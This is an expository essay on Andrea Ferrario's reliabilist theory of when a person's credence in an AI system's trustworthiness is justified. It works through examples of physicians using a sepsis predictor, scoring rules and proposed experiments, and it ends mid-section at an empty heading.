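# Andrea Ferrario's reliabilist account of justified credences in the trustworthiness of AI

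## From trusting AI to justifying confidence in it, 2018 to 2023

Andrea Ferrario's account of justified credence is a theory in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that gives a condition under which a person's level of confidence in an AI system's trustworthiness is justified. Ferrario, a philosopher at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, sketched the theory at a workshop in 2023 and published it in full a year later. It grew out of papers on trust that he wrote with Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò, and out of a separate debate over whether anyone is justified in believing the output of software whose workings nobody can follow.

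One of the opening examples in Ferrario (2024), *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, is a physician who uses a program that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose she works in intensive care and cannot inspect the model, but has to decide whether to act on its warnings. She is fairly confident that the program is trustworthy, perhaps because she has watched it for months, or perhaps because a colleague recommended it and the screen looks professional. What would make her confidence justified rather than lucky?

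The physician relies on the program when she depends on it for something she wants, in this case an early warning. Philosophers commonly take trust to be more than reliance but disagree about what it adds. In Ferrario's joint papers, trust mainly adds a readiness to rely on something without checking it. To believe a claim is to take it to be true, while a credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The physician might have a credence of 0.8 that the program is trustworthy. According to reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not know that the process is reliable.

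### Trust in layers

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, wanted a single model of both instinctive and considered trust, in people and in machines. (Later papers date the article to 2020, the year of its journal volume.) In their model, a trustor X relies on a trustee Y, in a given context, to perform an action that serves one of X's goals.

The bottom layer is simple trust. X simply trusts Y if X is willing to rely on Y and plans to do so without seeking or processing further information about Y's capabilities. Seeking and processing such information is called "control", or "monitoring" in the later papers. Simple trust requires no belief about Y. Examples are a small child's trust in its mother and a tourist's trust in a stranger whose hand gestures they follow to the hotel.

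In this account, trustworthiness is defined in terms of simple trust: Y is trustworthy for X if Y has properties that give X objective reasons to rely on Y without control. Reflective trust is the belief that Y is trustworthy. Paradigmatic trust combines the two, so X both believes Y is trustworthy and is willing to rely on Y without control. A person can have reflective trust without simple trust. For example, someone may judge a colleague trustworthy based on their record but be unable to stop checking their work because of an old hatred.

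One person can have several of these relations to the same system. In the paper's business example, a data scientist named Diana has helped build a prediction engine and has good grounds for trusting its predictions. But she lacks the expertise to judge whether the engine will benefit the company, so on that question she may have only simple trust.

In their model, Ferrario and colleagues measure reflective trust by the subjective probability with which X holds the belief in trustworthiness, which is in effect a credence. They state that this belief may be false and that paradigmatic trust may be irrational. They distinguish epistemic reasons for trusting an AI, which bear on whether the system is trustworthy, from pragmatic ones, such as the effort of checking it. But they give no test for when a particular degree of confidence is justified.

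Their definition also makes trustworthiness depend on more than the quality of the system. A cheap and inaccurate AI can be "relatively" trustworthy for a company that has to cut costs and has no better option, just as an unknown babysitter can be for a family deep in debt. They accept this and conclude that relative trustworthiness is a poor goal for developers. It would also be a poor thing for the physician to be confident about, since the sepsis program could become relatively trustworthy for her merely because the hospital had nothing else.

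The paper also raises the problem of systems that change, but sets it aside. Developers retrain many models on new data, so the same patient can get different results at different times. The authors suspect that a learning program can be as trustworthy as a fixed one only if someone keeps its learning under sufficient control. Ferrario returned to this problem in 2023.

### What explanations can justify

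Researchers often say that explainability, which means giving understandable reasons for an AI's outputs, fosters trust. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi asked what that could mean, and introduced justification into the account.

They kept the layers of the incremental model and required the belief in trustworthiness to be both justified and warranted, a term they take from the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a less trustworthy system would have received less trust. They also took from Jacovi and colleagues the idea of a contract, an explicit property, such as a minimum accuracy, that a system has to maintain in its context of use. On their definition, explainability fosters trust in an AI if and only if it supports a justified belief that the AI is trustworthy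 and, because of that belief, leads people to monitor the AI less.

They illustrate the possible combinations with four physicians:

| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified and warranted belief that the AI is trustworthy** | The trained physician, who has used the system many times and knows its error patterns | The careful physician, who finds it useful but only under supervision |
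| **No such belief** | The naive enthusiast, who goes by superficial talk among peers or a pleasant interface | The sceptic, who is new in the post and has never used the tool |

The trained physician and the enthusiast double-check the AI equally often. They differ only in how they became confident in it.

Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations mostly fail to meet their definition when the trust in question is the user's own. Showing a physician why the model produced an output does not make the model more accurate. If she uses the explanation to decide whether to accept the output, she is monitoring the model, which on their view is the opposite of trusting it. Testers can also establish reliability without explanations. Ferrario and Loi say it would be a mistake to rate an explainable model with limited testing above an opaque one that has succeeded in far more cases, and more varied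 ones.

Explanations give better support for trust when a patient trusts a physician and an AI as a pair. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist whose assessment of a skin lesion differs from an image classifier's. He hesitates to overrule the classifier because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his level of experience. An explanation then shows that the pixels with the most influence on its classification lie far from the lesion, so he goes with his own judgement. If this happens often enough, the pair makes fewer errors than it would without explanations, and the patient has more reason to trust it. Ferrario and Loi say that their argument is a priori and call for experiments to measure how reliable such pairs are.

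Ferrario and Loi write, almost in passing, that a user's beliefs about a system's trustworthiness are justified when they result from interactions with the system that are themselves a reliable way of finding out how reliable it is. This sentence matters more for Ferrario's later theory than any other in the paper. The reliable process here is the person's way of judging the machine, not the machine itself. As a candidate for such a process, they propose that a physician compare the AI's diagnoses with those she would have made alone. This is a weak test for a system meant to outperform the physician, since every case in which the system is right and she is wrong counts against the system. The paper offers no way to measure how weak the test is, and it treats trustworthiness, at least provisionally, as the same thing as reliability.

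### A number for trust

In the next joint paper, *How much do you trust me?*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) observed that philosophers had mostly treated trust as something one either has or lacks. They proposed a measure of its intensity, which depends on how much is at stake and how much monitoring the trustor plans.

Let *G* be the gain X expects if Y succeeds, *L* the loss if Y fails, and *p*(*m*) X's confidence of success when X plans to spend an amount *m* on monitoring. The stakes are the expected value of relying on Y:

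*S*(*m*) = *p*(*m*)·*G* − (1 − *p*(*m*))·*L*

On this account, trust must fall as planned monitoring rises if X's view of Y's reliability stays the same, and it must rise with the stakes if monitoring stays the same. A family of functions meets both requirements. In one convenient version, the level of trust is 1/(1 + *I*), where *I* is the integral of 1/*S* from zero monitoring up to the planned amount. With no monitoring, *I* is zero and trust is complete, at 1.

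In the worked example, a chief executive named Claire entrusts a project to her team. She expects to gain $150,000 if it succeeds and to lose $100,000 if it fails. Without any monitoring she would be 60% confident of success, which puts the stakes at $50,000. In the example, her confidence rises linearly with monitoring, and each extra dollar spent on monitoring adds a dollar to the stakes. She plans to spend $65,000, which raises her confidence to 86% and the stakes to $115,000. The integral is then ln(115,000/50,000), or about 0.83, and her trust is 1/1.83, or about 55% of full trust. Claire is therefore very confident that the project will succeed but only moderately trusting, because much of her confidence comes from her own supervision.

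This separates two things that people conflate in everyday talk, which is a real improvement on the two-by-two table. The exact figure deserves less weight because it depends on a free parameter that sets how quickly monitoring reduces trust, and another permitted value gives Claire 43% instead of 55%. The proposed way to set the parameter is to ask Claire how much she trusts her team when she plans hardly any monitoring, so the measure relies partly on the kind of self-report it was meant to improve on.

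Every input to the formula is Claire's own estimate, and the formula stays the same even if her 60% is a wild guess. Loi and colleagues also decline to explain trustworthiness in terms of reasons not to monitor. They have a good counterexample to any simple attempt, in which an employee is so forgetful that supervising him is useless. His boss leaves him unsupervised because he is not very trustworthy. By the spring of 2023, Ferrario and his co-authors had a measure of how much someone trusts, but no account of when the confidence behind the trust is justified.

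### Computational reliabilism and its missing definition

Work on justification had begun in another literature before these papers. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) discusses computer simulations, which have a problem philosophers call epistemic opacity. A simulation runs through too many steps for anyone to check them all. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results.

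Durán and Formanek answer with a version of Goldman's theory that they call computational reliabilism. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation (checks of the code against the mathematics and of the output against the world), robustness analysis (whether different models agree on a result), the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. These differ in strength, and expert knowledge alone is rather weak. Durán and Formanek are also stricter than Goldman, because they require a researcher who appeals to a verification method to have reasons for thinking the method reliable. Those reasons may depend on further methods, and they admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

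Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medical AI. They put little weight on transparency, for a reason that complements Ferrario and Loi's. A tool meant to show how an opaque algorithm works is usually opaque itself, and its heatmap does not prove that it depicts the algorithm correctly. Evidence of reliability has to come from outside the algorithm. They also argue that a justified belief in the output is necessary but not sufficient for a physician to act on it, since questions of responsibility and patient autonomy remain.

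Ferrario thinks computational reliabilism is an incomplete answer for the physician with the sepsis predictor. In *Through the Sands of Time*, an extended abstract for the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness in June 2023, he objects that it never defines "trustworthy". Without an independent definition, the reasoning is circular. We may believe that an AI's predictions are trustworthy because the AI is reliable, but the AI is reliable because it tends to produce trustworthy predictions.

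Ferrario's charge of circularity is fair as a criticism of the wording but probably too hard on the theory. Durán and Formanek first speak of a process that produces true beliefs about a simulation's results, and only then of trustworthy results. Reading "trustworthy" as "true" or "accurate" removes the circularity, and Ferrario himself wrote in 2024 that the term arguably means "accurate" in Durán and Jongsma's paper. The stronger part of his complaint still holds. A sepsis predictor may be accurate overall and still work badly for one group of patients or go offline every other night, and a physician who calls it trustworthy presumably means that it does neither. Computational reliabilism also addresses when she may believe a particular warning, whereas she wants to know how confident to be in the system that issues the warnings.

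In the abstract, Ferrario planned three steps. He would first review computational reliabilism and show that it has a problem with trustworthiness. He would then define the trustworthiness of an AI as something that changes over the system's life and has two sides. One is the actual trustworthiness, which designers measure while they build the system and which is generally unknown once it is in use. The other is the trustworthiness that users perceive. Finally, he would argue that credences suit the case better than all-or-nothing beliefs and borrow a theory of justified credence from the philosopher Weng Hong Tang. A working paper, *Justifying our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2023), followed seven weeks later, and the journal article with the same title appeared in November 2024.

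Reading the result as an update of the incremental model is a reconstruction, because Ferrario does not present it that way. The 2024 article and the workshop abstract both cite the trust papers of 2022 and 2023 but not the one of 2020. There is still a decent case for the connection. The subjective probability that measured reflective trust in 2020 is the same kind of thing as the credence that Ferrario set out to justify in 2023, and the 2022 paper, which he does cite, explicitly builds on the earlier layers. (He did not revise the model of trust itself until *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025).) On this reading, the new theory supplies the account of justification that the earlier work needed. It holds that a credence in a system's trustworthiness is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable way of assessing the system.

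## What makes a credence in trustworthiness justified: the 2024 account

Ferrario has to explain what it would mean for the sepsis program to be trustworthy before he can tell the physician when her confidence in it is justified.

### Trustworthiness as a set of contracts

Ferrario starts from contracts, which he and Loi had already used in 2022. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues introduced them to AI research in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), drawing on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's work on trust and commitment. They call an AI model trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract, and they hold that anyone who talks of trusting an AI has to make the contract explicit. One of their examples is a model that seems untrustworthy because it is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task. If an explanation reveals that the model is usually right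 about one part of the population, users can tell when to accept its answers even though its overall accuracy is still poor, so whether they can trust it depends on what they are trusting it to do.

Ferrario treats trustworthiness as a composite of the properties covered by a system's contracts, which for a sepsis predictor might be accuracy, fairness and uptime. The importance of each property varies with the use, and lower reliability might even help a system that makes digital art. Each property has a true level, which tends to fall after release because conditions change from those reflected in the developers' data. For instance, after a hospital adopts a new drug, its patients no longer resemble the earlier ones. The actual trustworthiness of system *S* at time *t*, written Tw_S(t), aggregates these levels. A redesign can raise it again after it has fallen. Aggregating the levels requires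 deciding how far good uptime can make up for poor fairness, and two hospitals could reasonably disagree about that.

Schlicker and Langer distinguished a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness users perceive in 2021, according to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023). Users cannot observe the actual level, so they rely on cues. Ferrario writes PTw_S(t, X) for the level that user *X* perceives at time *t*, a number from 0 to 1. This level results from an assessment process, the interactions in which users judge the relevant properties. The physician cannot inspect the training data or run thousands of security tests before deciding about a patient, but she can look at an explanation, compare similar cases, check for a certification label or read what other users concluded. The level she perceives may easily be too high or too low.

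Some philosophers would object at this point. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) argues that no AI can be trustworthy, because AI is not the kind of thing we can trust. Ryan considers three accounts of trust. On two of them, we expect those we trust to act out of goodwill or a commitment they can be held responsible for. AI satisfies neither account, because it has no feelings and bears no responsibility. If it fails, we are disappointed, as we are with a broken lift, but it has not betrayed us. AI can satisfy the third account, which treats trust as a rational prediction of what someone will do, but Ryan says this is only reliance. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but he is not trustworthy. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

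Ferrario answers that this view applies expectations from human relationships to machines without adequate justification. He prefers accounts that base trustworthiness on what a system can do and bring in human concerns through the ethical principles behind its contracts. His objection is a little hasty, since Ryan does give reasons, including the employer and the worry about responsibility. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 reply to critics of a different theory, has a better argument. People ordinarily say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust their neighbour's old wreck, and anyone who denies that this is trust has to explain why so many people are mistaken.

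Ferrario may not need to win this dispute, because his definitions work the same way if we replace "is trustworthy" with "keeps its contracts" throughout. The physician still wants to know how confident to be. The word "contract" also partly addresses the worry about responsibility, since Jacovi and colleagues chose it in part because it implies that the developer has an obligation.

### From beliefs to credences

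One of Ferrario's two reasons for replacing the belief that a system is trustworthy with a credence is that people's attitudes to AI come in degrees, which can differ between properties of the same system. He describes a physician who uses an AI to classify images of bone fractures. The system has not gone down for months, so the physician is highly confident that it is technically reliable. But it has recently mislabelled some images, so the physician has very little confidence in its accuracy. The physician's overall attitude depends on both, and a yes-or-no belief would leave out most of this detail.

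The other reason concerns what makes a belief or a credence right. A belief is right if it is true, but a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow is neither true nor false. It seems right if the chance of rain is 0.5. Ferrario takes this idea from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who compares a credence to an estimate of an object's mass, which is better the closer it comes to the real mass. If there is such a thing as the chance that the sepsis program is trustworthy, we can compare the physician's credence with it.

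Ferrario then identifies the credence with the perceived level. Where *P* is the claim that *S* is trustworthy:

*X*'s credence in *P* at *t* = PTw_S(t, X)

He finds this natural, because the higher the level a user perceives, the more confident she is that the system is worthy of trust. That is true as a rule of thumb, but a level of trustworthiness and a degree of confidence are different quantities. Suppose the physician's hospital requires a level of at least 0.7, and she has read a very thorough audit that puts the program at 0.72. The level she perceives, in the ordinary sense, is 0.72, but her confidence that the program meets the requirement should be close to 1.

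### The chance that a system is trustworthy

To define the chance, Ferrario treats each system as a member of a kind, which he characterises roughly by the function its members are meant to perform. Suppose a company installs *N* copies of a sepsis predictor in *N* hospitals. All the copies start at the same actual level. The designers set a threshold, a_S, which is the lowest level at which a copy still counts as trustworthy. At some later time *t*, someone tests every copy against the threshold. Each test is a Bernoulli trial, a random trial with two possible outcomes, in this case pass and fail. The objective probability *r* that a copy is trustworthy at *t* is its chance of passing. (He later took up the question of whether copies that have drifted apart are still the same system.)

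Suppose there are 100 copies and the threshold is 0.7. A year after installation, 90 of them reach it. If all the copies have the same chance of reaching the threshold, the best estimate of *r* is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.03. A credence of 0.9 is then about right for a physician at one of these hospitals. A credence of 0.6 is too low, even if her own copy is one of the ten that failed.

This construction adapts Longy's account of manufactured goods. In *Function and Probability* (2006), Longy asks what it means for a light bulb to have some probability of working. As a physical object, a particular bulb nearly always either works or does not, and a physicist could find out which. But the bulb also comes from a factory, whose managers may have chosen materials and inspections to keep defects under 0.5%. As a member of the population of bulbs made there, it has a more than 99.5% chance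 of working. Longy argues that this chance is objective and does not merely reflect our ignorance, provided that the members of the population share a causal history that explains the defect rate. Hairdryers from a single factory meet this condition, but the yellow hairdryers produced in Singapore in May 1999 do not.

### Vindication and justification

A credence is vindicated if and only if it equals the objective probability of the claim it is about. The physician's credence is therefore vindicated when

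PTw_S(t, X) = *r*

Ferrario also describes a perceived level of trustworthiness that meets this condition as "calibrated" to the system's actual trustworthiness. Forecasters instead call a forecaster calibrated if, for example, it rains on 80% of the days for which she announces an 80% chance of rain. Jacovi and colleagues link calibration to warranted trust, which must be caused by the system's trustworthiness.

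Ferrario argues that his definition is simpler and more precise than the usual ones because it does not require defining or measuring trust. It is also weaker. A user who settles on a credence of 0.9 because she likes the program's interface is calibrated if *r* happens to be 0.9. Jacovi and colleagues consider this kind of trust unwarranted, because someone could damage the underlying model without changing her mind.

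The requirement of justification is meant to exclude this sort of luck. Ferrario takes it from a theory that Tang (2016), in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, labels (Probability). Applied to AI, the theory counts an assessment process as reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of credences for which

|credence − *r*| ≤ ε

If the tolerance ε were zero, only exact matches would count, and people would hardly ever have justified credences. Tang mentions 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as possible tolerances and suggests that the context decides between them. He leaves "high proportion" vague on purpose, because the ordinary notion of justification is vague too. On Ferrario's definition, *X*'s credence in the trustworthiness of *S* at time *t* is justified if and only if a reliable assessment process causes it. The justification is stronger the closer the process tends to bring people's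 credences to *r*.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and *r* is 0.9, so that credences from 0.85 to 0.95 are close enough. One physician picks a number between 0 and 1 at random and happens to get 0.9. Her credence is vindicated but not justified, because her method would land within the tolerance only about one time in ten. Another physician reads a quarterly audit of all the copies, a method that has brought her within 0.05 of the chance 19 times out of 20. This quarter, a new drug has lowered *r* to 0.7 since the auditors finished, so her credence of 0.9 is off by 0.2, but it is still justified. Traditional reliabilism also allows a justified belief to be false, since a generally reliable process can sometimes produce a false belief.

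Like Goldman's theory, the account is externalist, meaning that justification can depend on facts outside the person's mind. The physician may therefore be justified without being able to tell that she is, which is a drawback for someone deciding whether to act on a warning. Ferrario says that his account has the limitations of other externalist accounts and does not claim to solve them.

The generality problem is a well-known difficulty for all such theories. We could describe the second physician as forming her credence by reading audits, by reading quarterly audits, or by reading an audit in a quarter when a new drug arrived. Each description has its own success rate, and we need a reason to prefer one. Tang sketches a solution in which the psychological mechanism that actually produced the credence determines which type of process is relevant. He admits that the solution is incomplete,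 but points out that reliabilists about ordinary belief have the same problem.

### The contrast with computational reliabilism

The 2024 account and computational reliabilism are both forms of reliabilism, but they apply it to different things.

| | Computational reliabilism | Ferrario's account |
|---|---|---|
| **What has to be reliable** | The algorithm | The process by which users assess the system |
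| **What is justified** | A belief in the algorithm's output | A credence that the system is trustworthy |
| **What trustworthiness includes** | Arguably only accuracy | Every contract, such as those for accuracy, fairness and technical reliability |

The difference is clearest with a bad system. Suppose only one copy in ten of a sepsis predictor meets its threshold, mostly because the predictions are poor. Computational reliabilism gives a physician no justification for believing its warnings. But if she uses a reliable process to arrive at a credence of 0.1 that the program is trustworthy, Ferrario would call that credence justified. Someone can also be justified in believing an excellent algorithm's outputs but not in her confidence that it is trustworthy, if that confidence comes only from its interface. The two theories therefore compete less than the charge of circularity might suggest,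 and a physician could use both.

### Problems with the chance

The weakest part of the account is *r*. The examples that follow are not Ferrario's, but they use only his definitions.

Suppose tests have established that the program in one hospital has a level of 0.72 and the program in another has a level of 0.95. The threshold is 0.7, so both certainly pass. Each has a probability of 1 of being trustworthy, and the only vindicated credence is 1. For a third program at 0.69, the only vindicated credence is 0. A calibrated credence therefore tracks whether a system passes, and it can be the same for a barely acceptable program as for an excellent one. Whether a system passes is a reasonable thing to be confident about, but this account does not fit well with the idea that users over- or underestimate the system's actual level. The level still matters indirectly, because a program at 0.72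 is more likely than one at 0.95 to fall below the threshold by next month, so credences about next month should differ.

The source of an intermediate chance is also unclear. A single copy with a fixed level either reaches the threshold or does not, like Longy's bulb considered as a physical object. Longy's *Two probabilities of dysfunction and two kinds of chance* argues that the chance an artefact has as an instance of its type is equally objective. Even so, we get 0.9 only when we consider the copy as one of the hundred, and the figure changes with the group. Suppose all 50 copies in large hospitals passed, but only 40 of the 50 in small ones did. The estimated chance is now 1 for a copy in a large hospital and 0.8 for one in a small hospital. With a tolerance of 0.05, a physician's credence of 0.9 is close enough if the group is all hundred copies, but not if it is either half.

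Longy answers this problem for hairdryers by arguing that, although genuine populations can overlap, the market keeps different manufacturers' defect rates so close that the choice of population makes little difference. That is much less plausible for AI. The copies of a program are identical when they leave the developer, and any later differences between them come from the hospitals' different patients and equipment. No obvious pressure keeps their failure rates close. The copies also share their code, so a change in medical practice that makes one unreliable may make most of them unreliable in the same month. Ferrario assumes that trials are independent. If failures are correlated, 90 passes out of 100 are weaker evidence about the chance than they would be if the trials were independent.

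One could count runs of a single system instead of copies. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024), in *Prior to Trust*, call a system trustworthy for a given output if the frequency of that output over repeated trials stays within an acceptable distance of its expected probability. But the expected probability is relative to a particular agent, so the same system can be trustworthy for one person and not for another, whereas Ferrario wanted an actual level of trustworthiness that is the same for everyone.

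Ferrario says that the use of *r* is "primarily theoretical". He needs it to define justification, and it is usually unknown, as is the chance that a patient in intensive care will develop sepsis. Researchers who want a number can model it from the system's history, including its past retrainings, its critical malfunctions and earlier measurements of its level. That is a fair reply to the complaint that *r* is unobservable, but it does not settle which history to use. A model based on all hundred copies and a model based on the small hospitals will give different answers, and the definition of justification requires one of them to be correct. The practical side is also unsettled. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of conference papers, concluded that researchers still do not understand how to align perceived with actual trustworthiness using concrete measures.

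Tang set out (Probability) to reject it. One of his objections is that an omniscient being who gave credence 1 to every truth would not count as perfectly justified. Another concerns cases of this kind. He imagines that Jack asserts something he knows to be true 60% of the time and something he knows to be false the other 40%. Unknown to his listeners, the objective probability of each assertion is either 1 or 0. A credence of 0.6 in each assertion seems justified, yet it is never close to the objective probability. Certification labels could put the physician in the same position. Suppose 80% of the programs with a certain label meet their thresholds, each program has a fixed level, and she knows nothing else about them. A credence of 0.8 in each labelled program seems exactly right, but it is off by 0.2 for the programs that meet their thresholds and by 0.8 for those that don't.

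Tang instead defends (Grounds), which takes the person's evidence into account. A credence of *x* in a claim is justified if it is based on some ground, such as the label, and the claim's probability given that ground is about *x*. The person must also have no more inclusive ground that would give a different probability. On this theory, the physician's credence of 0.8 is justified, but it would not be if she also remembered a run of false alarms last week and ignored them.

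(Grounds) would repair much of Ferrario's account. The physician's evidence would help to pick out the relevant group. If she knows only that her program is one of the hundred, her credence should be about 0.9, and if she also knows that her hospital is small, it should be about 0.8. But each system would no longer have a single *r* at each time. Two users could have different justified credences in the same copy, and calibration would depend on what each of them knew as well as on the system.

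Even then, it would not be obvious why anyone should want a credence that matches an objective probability. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raises this difficulty for Tang's theory in the blog post *What is justified credence?*, and it applies equally to Ferrario's. Pettigrew answers that we value accuracy, meaning high credences in truths and low credences in falsehoods. Matching the probability that one's evidence supports is worthwhile because it gives the best accuracy one can expect.

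## Measuring whether an assessment process is reliable

Whether the physician's confidence is justified depends on how well her way of judging the sepsis program tends to work, so it would help to be able to grade it. Ferrario proposes a formula. Take *N* credences that users formed by assessing a system over some period, and score each one by how close it came to the objective probability *r* at that time. The reliability of the assessment process is then

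reliability = average score / (1 + ε)

where ε is the tolerance from the definition of justification. He allows any scoring rule and names two. For a credence *c*, the linear score is 1 − |*c* − *r*| and the Brier score is 1 − (*c* − *r*)². Both equal 1 when the credence matches *r*. The formula gives 0 if every user is certain that a system is trustworthy when it has no chance of being so, or certain that it is untrustworthy when *r* is 1. It gives its highest value if every credence is exactly right. That value is 1/(1 + ε), so with a tolerance of 0.05 a perfect process gets only 0.952.

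The following example is not Ferrario's. Suppose *r* is 0.9, ε is 0.05, and two assessment processes have each produced four credences.

| | Credences | Reliability, linear | Reliability, Brier | Credences within 0.05 of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Process A** | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.943 | None |
| **Process B** | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.914 | Three of four |

Suppose process A is off by 0.1 in each of four assessments, while process B is off by 0.4 in one and exact in the other three. The linear rule gives them the same score because their total error is equal. The Brier rule gives A the better score because it squares the errors, so one large miss counts for more than four small ones. But the definition requires a high proportion of credences to fall within the tolerance. If the tolerance is below 0.1, three of B's credences meet it and none of A's do. The formula and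 the definition can therefore give different answers about which process is more reliable.

Raising the tolerance also makes the definition's test easier to pass but lowers the formula's results. If ε rises to 0.1, all of A's credences fall within it and A now passes the test easily, yet both linear results drop to 0.818. The formula divides every process's average by the same number, so the tolerance cannot change the ranking. It also includes no test of whether any credence falls within the tolerance.

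Ferrario describes a lower ε as a better approximation, so a more charitable reading may be that ε is the smallest tolerance that a high proportion of a process's own credences meet. If three quarters counts as high, ε is 0.1 for A and 0 for B, and B ranks higher under both rules (0.9 to 0.818 with the linear rule). If "high" means all four, B's ε is 0.4, its linear result falls to 0.643, and A ranks higher. The ranking then depends on what counts as "a high proportion", which Tang left vague on purpose. It would be simpler to drop the division and report both the average score and the share of credences within the tolerance.

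### Scoring against chances or against results

A bigger practical problem is that *r* is usually unknown. In the 2023 abstract, Ferrario said that his measure generalises existing ways of scoring the processes that produce credences, including those of Pettigrew and the philosopher Jeff Dunn. But unlike his account, theirs compare credences with how often claims are true.

On Dunn's account, as Pettigrew explains it in *What is justified credence?*, a process is perfectly reliable if 80% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other credence it produces. The count includes similar situations that could easily have arisen. A researcher can estimate a process's reliability for sepsis programs by testing whether the programs meet their thresholds, without knowing any program's chance of meeting them. Dunn's account also gives a sensible result for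 the certification label that was a problem for Ferrario's account, since a credence of 0.8 in each labelled program is perfectly calibrated if 80% of them pass.

Dunn himself doubts that this kind of reliability is enough for justification. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with an urn of 100 numbered balls, half of them white. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white. A process that uses only the number gives a credence of 0.5 that ball 73 is white, while one that also uses the colour gives a credence of 1. Both processes are well calibrated, but only the credence of 1 seems justified.

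Ferrario's measure has a similar problem when *r* is the share of copies that pass. Suppose 90 of 100 copies of the sepsis program pass, and a test shows the physician that her own copy has failed. If she lowers her credence to 0.1, her linear score is 0.2, while a colleague who ignores the test and stays at 0.9 scores 1. A measure of good assessment should not give a higher score to someone for ignoring the best evidence available.

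Pettigrew requires, as Tang does, that a justified credence draw on all the relevant evidence the person has. It should also have the highest or nearly the highest expected accuracy given that evidence. He measures accuracy with "strictly proper" rules. Under such a rule, if the probability of a claim is 0.9, a credence of 0.9 has a higher expected score than any other. He argues that the same credences are justified under his account, Tang's preferred theory, and Dunn's account with the same evidence requirement added.

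The choice between Ferrario's two rules matters when researchers score credences against test results. Suppose a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and each program has a 0.9 chance of passing. Under the linear rule, a credence of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.82, but a credence of 1 has an expected score of 0.9, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Under the Brier rule, a credence of 0.9 has the higher expected score, 0.91 compared with 0.90. The expected Brier score against results is lower than Ferrario's Brier score by *r*(1 − *r*), whatever the credence. Scoring against results should therefore, on average, rank two processes that assess the same systems in the same order as Ferrario's Brier score does, even if nobody estimates *r*.

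Scoring against results would also fix the problem with the failed copy. The physician's 0.1 would get a Brier score of 0.99 and her colleague's 0.9 would get 0.19. Ferrario does not propose this version, but it seems better than his for practical purposes.

### The proposed experiments

Ferrario suggests experiments in which participants use versions of an AI that come with different information about its past, such as design documentation, audit results, dated certification labels or summaries of other users' conclusions. The experimenters could simulate systems that stay stable, degrade slowly or degrade quickly. They would ask participants how trustworthy the system seems as they use it, calculate how reliable these assessments are, and see how reliability changes with the information and the rate of decline. Ferrario also wants to know whether people who assess a system more reliably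 are better at accepting its correct predictions and rejecting its incorrect ones.

This design needs the degrading systems because a study with only stable systems could not tell careful users from lucky ones. Someone who always says 0.9 without looking at anything gets a perfect average score on a system whose chance stays at 0.9. If the chance falls from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 over four rounds, that person's average linear score is only 0.7.

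In a simulation, the experimenters can set the chance themselves. In a field study, they would have to model it from the system's history, which is much the same information that Ferrario would give to participants. The study would therefore partly test whether users can reproduce the researchers' model, which might be wrong.

Work on a related system shows how hard it is to put trustworthiness and trust on one scale. *CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a prototype chatbot that continuously estimates both and responds when they diverge. Fifteen participants used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer sometimes introduced flaws into the answers and recorded how serious they were, which lowered the trustworthiness score. The trust score came mostly from whether participants accepted each answer, and partly from their ratings. The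 study was small and observational, and it did not test Ferrario's account.

The system classified all 15 sessions as "under-trust" before participants had typed anything, although they had reported a fairly positive attitude to trusting the chatbot, averaging about 5 out of 7. This happened because the machine's score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge benchmark, while the human scores came from a questionnaire and started between 0.540 and 0.746. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they had not established that the two scores were comparable, even though both run from 0 to 1 and both are supposed to be probabilities of trustworthiness.

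The tolerance also did not work as intended. It was 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.06 for legal ones, so that the system would react most readily where mistakes were most serious. But it reacted least often in the legal sessions, at 64% of steps against 82% in the financial ones, because the gaps in the legal sessions happened to be smaller. Human scores also stayed the same after 16 of the 25 flaws. Participants may have missed the flaws, or the score may have been too crude to register their reaction.

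Ferrario's experiments would face the same difficulty if researchers converted a rating of 5 out of 7 into a credence of 0.71 (or 0.67, depending on the conversion). They could avoid some of it by asking participants how likely it is that the system currently meets a stated standard and then testing whether it does, so that the credence and the test result concern the same claim.

### Which process, and which cases

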